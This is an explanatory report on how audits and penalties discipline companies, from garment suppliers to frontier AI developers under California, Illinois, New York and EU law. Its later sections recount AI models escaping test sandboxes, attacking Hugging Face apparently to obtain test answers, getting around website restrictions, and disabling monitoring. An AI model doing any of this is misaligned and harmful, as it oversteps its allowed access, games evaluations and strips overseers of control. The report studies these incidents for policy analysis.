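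The threat gave suppliers a reason to avoid failing, but not necessarily to do better than that. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* studied another retailer with a good reputation on labour issues and found that the retailer dropped the worst factories but did not order more from those that improved. If anything, orders grew at factories where standards had got worse.

### How much does a bad reputation cost?

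A supplier can lose its main customer after a bad audit. Most large companies sell to many customers, who may never hear of a violation or may not care. Economists estimate this wider loss from share prices. When news of misconduct breaks, they measure how far the company's value falls compared with the rest of the market, and then subtract what they can explain in other ways:

**reputational loss = fall in market value − expected legal costs − correction of an inflated share price**

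The last term matters in accounting fraud, where the shares were overpriced to begin with. The remainder is what investors expect the company to lose through lower sales or more expensive borrowing.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this method to 478 violations by American companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies lost market value, but only about as much as they paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs. Investors apparently expected customers to keep buying as before. Shimshack's review says that polluting companies have lower market values, and these results suggest that most of the difference comes from legal costs.

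Accounting fraud has cost American companies far more in lost reputation than in legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their finances. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 from expected legal penalties and $2.71, over seven times as much, from lost reputation.

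The two American studies differ in period and method as well as in the type of misconduct. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares different kinds of misconduct within a single system, British financial regulation. The regulators usually announced a case only once it was over, together with the penalty, so the share price reacted to a single piece of news.

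| Study | Misconduct | Who was harmed | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly | Environmental violations, US | Mostly neighbours and the public | Little or none beyond legal costs |
| Karpoff, Lee and Martin | Accounting fraud, US | Investors | More than 7 times the legal penalties |
| Armour, Mayer and Polo | Breaches of financial rules, UK | Customers, investors or third parties | Nearly 9 times the fine on average, but none where only third parties were harmed |

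This is probably because customers and investors can change the terms on which they deal with the company. A bank that sells its customers bad pensions gives them reason to distrust its other products and move their money. But if the bank is careless about money laundering, the victims of the crimes are mostly people who never had an account there, so they have no business to withdraw, and the bank's customers have lost nothing. Similarly, few of DuPont's neighbours could have hurt the company by giving up Teflon.

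These estimates are less exact than they look. If investors expected bigger lawsuits than the company eventually faced, the method counts the difference as lost reputation. The regulator also chose which American fraud cases to pursue, and those were probably worse than average.

The news in the British study came from a regulator that had investigated and penalised the company, and the American companies also faced legal action. The losses therefore show how much a legal finding can add to a fine. A private audit report with no official action behind it might move share prices much less.

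### How financial audits get their force

Financial auditors cannot fine anyone, yet companies take their findings seriously, partly because lenders write audits into loan agreements. An agreement may require the borrower to deliver audited accounts within four months of each year-end and to keep its debt below three times its earnings. If the auditor refuses to approve the accounts, or the audited figures show too much debt, the borrower has broken the agreement and the lender can demand repayment. More often, lenders use the breach to negotiate a higher interest rate or more security.

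Stock exchanges can also suspend trading in a company's shares, and eventually delist it, if it doesn't publish the audited accounts they require every year. Its shareholders would then find it much harder to sell, and the company would struggle to raise money by issuing new shares.

Audits also affect the price of credit directly. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Minnis (2011) studied privately held American companies, which generally have no legal duty to be audited. Those with audited accounts paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than those without, a difference of about $70,000 a year on a $10 million loan. Some of the difference may arise because well-run companies are more willing to be audited. But lenders also gave more weight to audited figures when they set the rate, which suggests that they valued the audit itself.

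An auditor's opinion is easy to use in this way because it is short and follows a standard form. A lender can see whether the auditor approved the accounts without reading the working papers. Gap's system had the same advantage. Its auditors could record hundreds of kinds of violation, but the managers who placed the orders received an automatic message listing only the factories that had failed.

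However, the law backs this commercial pressure. Securities law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, courts enforce the loan agreements, and investors can sue auditors for careless work. Financial audits therefore show how commercial pressure works alongside legal penalties, but are poor evidence of what it would achieve without them.

### Self-regulation with and without a regulator nearby

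Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked more directly at how much voluntary efforts depend on the law. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had joined a programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that find, report and fix their own violations. These plants had in effect promised to regulate themselves, and Short and Toffel examined which of them did.

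Plants were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Plants with a poor record were much less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's wish to do the right thing but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Regulators choose which plants to watch, so other differences between plants may explain part of the link between close surveillance and follow-through.

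One of their results seems to conflict with the Gap study. Plants kept their promises more often when they had joined without an explicit threat of sanctions, whereas Gap's failing suppliers improved only after Gap threatened them. A plant that volunteers without being threatened probably cares about compliance already, and a threat could weaken that motive, as Earnhart and Friesen also suspected at chemical plants. Gap's suppliers, by contrast, had signed the code of conduct to win orders, and the ones that failed had shown they would not follow it for its own sake. A background threat may be enough for willing firms, while unwilling ones need to know what will happen if they don't comply.

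### When can buyers stand in for a regulator?

A commercial threat works only if the buyer can leave and its leaving would hurt the supplier. Suppose a factory earns $100,000 a year from each of five buyers and needs a sprinkler system that costs $300,000. If one buyer threatens to leave and the factory could replace it within a year, the factory risks losing at most $100,000 and will not install the system. If all five would leave together, it risks losing $500,000 a year and has good reason to install it. This is probably why the Accord and the Alliance needed so many members. A buyer that depends on one supplier can make only a weak threat, because leaving would hurt its own business.

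The buyer must also be able to understand the finding and trust it. A pass or a fail is easy to act on, but it is reliable only if the audit was sound, as the certificate at Ali Enterprises showed. A buyer that pays for an audit mainly to protect its reputation may prefer not to learn about problems.

Finally, the harm has to fall on someone with bargaining power. This is the hardest condition for an AI developer's customers, insurers and investors to meet if the people at risk are strangers. Garment workers in Bangladesh had little power over the brands whose clothes they made. The Accord gave their unions some by letting them take a brand to arbitration. Similarly, nearby employers improved after OSHA's press releases only where unions were strong. If victims have no bargaining power and no contract gives them any, a company can lose very little by harming them unless the law makes it pay.

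## What have AI audits and safety commitments achieved with little or no enforcement?

Academic researchers, city officials and government testers have examined AI products despite having little or no power to punish the companies responsible. The companies fixed many of the faults they found, especially when the fix also improved the product. There is much less evidence that companies acted on findings when doing so would have reduced sales or delayed a release.

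### Face-analysis software after a public audit

The best-measured case is Gender Shades, a 2017 audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers had no power to fine the companies, but they sent them the results in December 2017 and published the results, with the companies' names, about seven weeks later.

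*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs of members of parliament. It also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The table shows each product's error rate for the group it handled worst minus its error rate for the group it handled best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
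|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the new versions gave customers a better product.

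In 2018, Amazon and Kairos performed about as badly as the named companies had before the audit. Nobody had tested these two in 2017, so they may have improved too.

The named companies may also have tuned their software to this test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper contained enough detail for a company to assemble the same set. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers with a software confidence score above 99 percent.

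When one American paper mill was fined, compliance at other mills improved almost as much as at the fined mill. A public audit that named three software companies seems to have had much less effect on their competitors. Kairos, one of those competitors, knew about the audit and had responded publicly, but six months later its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps other firms learn from a fine that the regulator may come to them next, but learn little from a single academic study about whether anyone will test their products. Kairos was also small and may have needed more time.

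Later results suggest that companies improve mainly on what auditors have tested. Amazon also released a new version after researchers published its results. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that Amazon's and Microsoft's products then had their smallest disparities in guessing gender, the task researchers had publicly audited. Serious problems remained in other face-analysis tasks. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

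The companies took a more expensive step in June 2020. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. Civil rights groups, shareholders and a senator had cited the audit in letters, so the audit probably helped. But the companies acted only after nationwide protests over racial equity, and by then several cities had restricted the technology. Sales to the police were probably also a small part of each company's business.

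### A law with compulsory audits and small fines

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* relies on fines as well as publicity. Employers may use software to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the software. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500 each, and every day of use is a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

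The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. In the city's own example, a tool selects 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

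For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit report.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, so one company might need an audit while another with identical software does not. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count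 the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Some employers probably withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool.

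The fines gave employers little reason to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a full year of violations at $547,500. If the city had fined one such employer in a hundred that amount, the expected penalty would have been about $5,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with low ratios would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

In practice, the chance of a fine was very low. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years. It called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints from the public, but when the Comptroller's staff tested its hotline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was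 told to complain to the employer.

The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department had not followed its own written procedure or asked the city's technology office for help.

Outside researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having posted an audit. Employers that hadn't posted one therefore escaped even this light check, which gave them another reason not to post one.

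The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that it fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with these audits and DLA Piper advises employers, so both gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

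New York's experience shows that a law can require audits without producing much public information about the tools. It doesn't show whether a fine of $1,500 a day is enough to make employers comply, because hardly any employer had reason to expect one.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report on their models' limitations and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. There was no penalty for breaking these promises and no system for checking whether companies kept them.

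Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. A company earned a point on a question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

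The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple scored lowest with 13. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers.

Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

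A low score may mean only that a company published little. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have less to protect.

A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything either. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House asked for.

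### Flaws found by government testers and by developers

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models. Neither can fine developers, but developers have fixed flaws these bodies reported. In 2025, for example, the US center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

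AISI reported a more serious problem in August 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The finding changed practice at both Anthropic and AISI, which no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests.

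Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents a few days earlier, which it found when it checked its own records after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its response. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It built a monitor that stops a test when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also asked outside testers to keep models off the internet by default and to check the connection before every test.

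Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, and some tasks reward a model for cheating. To see whether this could explain the incidents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that reward cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations, so the company suspects that flawed tasks were one of several causes of the incidents.

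While assembling records for METR, a research organisation it had asked to investigate independently, Anthropic found more tests with internet access and, in them, a fourth incident that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside review was therefore useful even before METR had reported anything. But METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only with Anthropic's consent, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

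In October, Anthropic reported milder cases from its own tests and everyday internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee, among other examples. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

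Anthropic made these changes without being fined, though California's frontier AI law already allowed penalties and may have influenced the decision. It also had commercial reasons to act, because few customers want a model that might attack someone else's computers.

News of these incidents seems to have affected other companies more than the face-analysis audit did. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review and also showed Anthropic that a model might escape even from a properly sealed test environment. Anthropic could use this information immediately because it ran similar tests on similar models.

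### Cheap fixes and costly ones

| Finding | Who found it | What the companies did | Main cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis software often failed on darker-skinned women | Outside researchers | Released better versions within about six months | Data and engineering |
| Some hiring tools might discriminate | Auditors paid by employers | Published few results | Risk of lawsuits |
| ChatGPT Agent had two security flaws | US government testers | Fixed them within a business day | A quick repair |
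| Claude models attacked real systems during tests | AISI and Anthropic | Paused tests and some training, then added safeguards | Weeks of lost research time |
| Claude got around limits on real websites | Anthropic | Cut live web access for internal evaluations | Less realistic tests |

Most of the fixes cost little compared with the value of the product, and they gave the company something it wanted anyway. Cutting off web access may make Anthropic's evaluations less realistic, but customers can still use Claude as before. Publishing a bad result from a hiring audit, by contrast, mainly helped people who might sue the employer.

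Anthropic's security work earlier in 2026 was more expensive. In April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Of these cases, this comes closest to a frontier developer accepting a real commercial cost without facing a penalty. But the company was responding to its own assessment of the risks, including attacks on its systems and theft of its models, and it did not mention delaying a release.

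Even Anthropic's own findings did not always lead to a fix. Its staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic had also described milder forms of the behaviour behind the 2026 incidents in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model, but the behaviour still recurred in a worse form. Penalties might not solve this problem, because developers may not yet know how to remove such behaviour completely.

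None of these cases shows an outside finding delaying a frontier model's release or leading a developer to withdraw one. The closest example is IBM, which gave up facial recognition sales more than two years after an outside audit, and after mass protests. Some cases may never have become public, since a company doesn't have to disclose that it postponed a model because of a bad test result. But a developer that wants a reputation for caution would have good reason to announce the delay.

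Competition makes findings of this kind harder to act on. A company can fix a bug in a day without losing anything to its rivals, but if it holds back a model for six months, it may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same problem. Anthropic says it has put safety ahead of speed within its own company, but it thinks slowing the whole field requires coordination between governments and industry.

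## What penalties stand behind the monitoring of frontier AI developers?

Four laws set penalties for the companies that train the most capable AI models, one each in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The largest fines under the American laws equal minutes of a leading developer's revenue. The EU can impose far larger fines and make a developer withdraw a model. By early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have penalised a developer under any of the four. The most serious case so far, California's suit against OpenAI, appears to rest on older laws.

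| Law | Who checks | What triggers a penalty | Maximum | Start | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No compulsory audit; a state emergency office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue | Missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | $1m per violation | January 2026 | No known penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | Much the same as in California | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
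| Illinois, SB 315 | A private auditor every year; the state emergency agency and the attorney general | The same as in California, plus failing to have an audit | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Breaking the rules deliberately or negligently, withholding information or access, ignoring a demand for changes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | First information requests in August 2026; no known fine |

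The three state laws are very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits (DLA Piper, 2026). All three require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In Illinois, a developer is large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

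Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states. A developer could not easily avoid the laws by moving.

### Does a bad audit finding carry a penalty in Illinois?

From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's main section, which covers the framework and related reports. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies.

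The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements.

A bad report has no penalty attached to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the failures for which the attorney general can seek a fine:

- failing to publish or send a required document, or producing one that does not comply
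- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework
- failing to have the audit done
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow the developer's own framework

Some bad audit findings would describe a violation, but the attorney general would still have to sue and prove it. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer released a model without a test that its framework requires, that a single overworked employee handles all its incident reports, and that its framework sets the threshold for dangerous capabilities too high. The developer could be penalized for skipping the test, but not for understaffing unless its framework promised more staff or an incident goes unreported. The high threshold might not even come up in an audit, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied, and the law sets no minimum standard for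 the threshold. New York City's law on hiring software has a similar gap, because an employer can publish a very poor audit result and still comply.

The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. It can also respond to a bad finding by loosening its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would not excuse the earlier violation, but the next audit would apply the looser framework.

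A bad audit finding can still increase a developer's legal risk. The law exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company can hardly claim good faith if it keeps telling the public that it follows its framework after an auditor has told it that it doesn't. The audit report could also save the attorney general much of the work of finding a violation.

How much work the report saves depends on how much of it the attorney general can read. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must describe and justify what it removed. The law gives the authorities no explicit right to the full report.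 However, its public-records exemption mentions unredacted reports in their possession, so legislators evidently expected them to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and the law gives nobody else a right to sue over a violation. If the attorney general does nothing, the remaining pressure on the developer comes from people who read the published version.

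### Ten minutes of revenue

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which is about $95,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | OpenAI revenue equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, a year without the required registration, at $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 4 minutes |
| California, one violation, or New York and Illinois, first violation | $1m | 10 minutes |
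| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3m | Half an hour |
| Illinois, ten violations at the maximum | $28m | 5 hours |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.5bn | 11 days |

Because these maximums are fixed, they can be too small to deter a very large firm. Suppose that following its framework would make a developer delay a model by a month and lose 1 percent of that month's revenue. If its annual revenue were $50 billion, it would lose about $42 million. A $3 million fine would not change its decision, even if the fine were certain.

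The fines are a better deterrent for duties that cost little. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, so a developer saves money by skipping the audit even if a fine is certain. Each later violation could bring a fine of up to $3 million, so skipping the audit stops saving money once the chance of the maximum fine exceeds two-thirds. A leading developer would probably have the audit done anyway, because a public lawsuit over a missing audit would embarrass it far more than the fine.

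The total could be higher if courts count a repeated breach as several violations. The Illinois law sets a maximum fine for each violation but does not explain how to count them, and no court has yet had to decide. If a developer breaks the same rule in its framework every day for a month, a court might find one violation or 30. Thirty violations would allow fines of up to $88 million, more than the cost of the delay in the example.

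Illinois also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing an annual disclosure statement. The state cannot refuse or revoke this registration because of a bad audit, as it could with a licence, and the specific fine for operating without it is only $1,000 a day. The registration may matter more as a source of funding for the regulator. Developers must share the cost of administering the law, so the state can hire staff without relying on general taxes. Mine and rail inspectors did not follow up on violations they had found partly because they had too few staff.

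The Commission calculates the maximum EU fine from the developer's turnover in the previous financial year. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was only about $13 billion, so a fine on the company in 2026 could not have exceeded about $400 million.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The AI Office can demand documents, ask questions and test a model itself. If its evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

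In the EU, a bad finding can therefore lead directly to a demand for changes, without the Commission having to show that the developer broke its own framework. EU law comes closer than any of the state laws to giving the finding legal force, although the Commission still has to decide to act on it.

Withdrawing a model could also cost a developer more than the fine. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, including $10 billion from the EU, and all of its EU revenue depends on one model. Each day off the market would cost about $27 million, so lost sales would exceed $1.5 billion after 55 days. Unlike a fine, the loss would continue until the developer fixed the problem.

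The threat of a market ban has limits. The Commission may hesitate to take a model away from the European businesses that rely on it. The developer could keep selling the model elsewhere, or offer Europeans an older one and lose fewer customers. A ban also does little about a model still in testing. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had not yet released, and withdrawing a product in Europe would not have stopped an experiment in OpenAI's own research network.

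The AI Office has only just begun to use these powers. It sent its first information requests in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine. It can fine a developer up to the same 3 percent maximum for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. But asking questions takes a regulator little effort and does not show that it would be willing to withdraw a popular product.

Staffing may also limit the AI Office. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, who also worked on research funding, industrial policy and the rules for other AI systems. Testing a frontier model takes specialists whom the developers are also trying to hire. Because few companies train such models, the office can focus on a handful of developers, and the number of staff would then matter less.

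### The first alleged violation of California's law

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group argued that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

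OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra protection against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require this protection only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

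The dispute shows how hard it is to penalise a company for breaking a rule it wrote itself. Unlike a paper mill's permit, a safety framework may contain a sentence that supports both readings, and the company that wrote it can say which one it meant. An attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company's reading of its own document is wrong, and the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

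An audit might have helped here. In Illinois, the auditor would have to report whether the developer had complied and explain any deviation. The attorney general would then have an expert's opinion, rather than having to rely on an outside group's reading of public documents. California has no such requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that New York does not either.

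California has not publicly penalised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general may have found no violation, may still be investigating or may have chosen not to act. Other developers cannot tell which, so they have learned little about their risk of being penalised, except that an accusation by an outside group does not quickly lead to a fine.

### An attack that developers need not report

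The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different problem with SB 53. Large developers must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

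In that evaluation, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks to measure how well its models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected them to outside software libraries. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

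Illinois law would probably not have required a report either. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This case is closer to the legal definition because the agents were not being tested, but the company could still dispute how much they had increased catastrophic risk.

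A developer cannot be fined for failing to report an incident it has no duty to report. Illinois sets a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but a shorter deadline does not help when an event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident. KQED points out that other leading developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his earlier bill, and he softened the new bill after industry objections. He told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not done.

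### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. No court has ruled on these allegations.

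OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

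The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community, but not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), an online summary of the complaint, describes claims of nuisance, deception and unfair conduct under the same two laws. The suit therefore appears not to seek SB 53's penalties.

The suit's use of older laws is somewhat surprising, because two of its allegations resemble violations of SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of making misleading statements about safety. One possible reason is that SB 53 covers the published framework and catastrophic risks, whereas the suit also concerns other policies and smaller harms. Another is that SB 53 provides only for fines, while a nuisance claim lets a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

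The fines in the suit may be small too. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The total again depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. If each counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the court instead counted 300,000 users whom OpenAI had misled, the total would be $1.5 billion, or 3 percent of the company's annualised revenue.

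A large count is plausible. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. The attorney general would still have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and a statement about laboratory security may have reached or influenced few ordinary users.

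It is also unclear what profits OpenAI would have to give up. The company still spends more than it earns, and there is no simple way to calculate how much it gained from testing a model with too few precautions. A court order about testing would probably affect OpenAI more than having to pay money, since it could slow the development of new models. The judge would need someone to check whether OpenAI complied, and outside auditors are an obvious choice. Violating a court order can also bring much heavier sanctions than breaking a voluntary framework.

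### What the suit reveals about monitoring

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded mainly with redacted copies of a few dozen messages and information that was already public.

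If this is true, the state struggled to get the facts, and higher fines under SB 53 would not have solved that problem. The EU's power to fine a developer for incomplete answers is aimed at this problem. A company's refusal to share records may also be an ordinary legal dispute over how much a subpoena covers, so the allegation alone does not prove that the company was hiding anything.

The suit does make the threat of legal action more credible. Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is fast for a complicated case, and asked for changes to OpenAI's core research as well as money. Other developers now know that California may sue over an incident even when SB 53 does not require them to report it.

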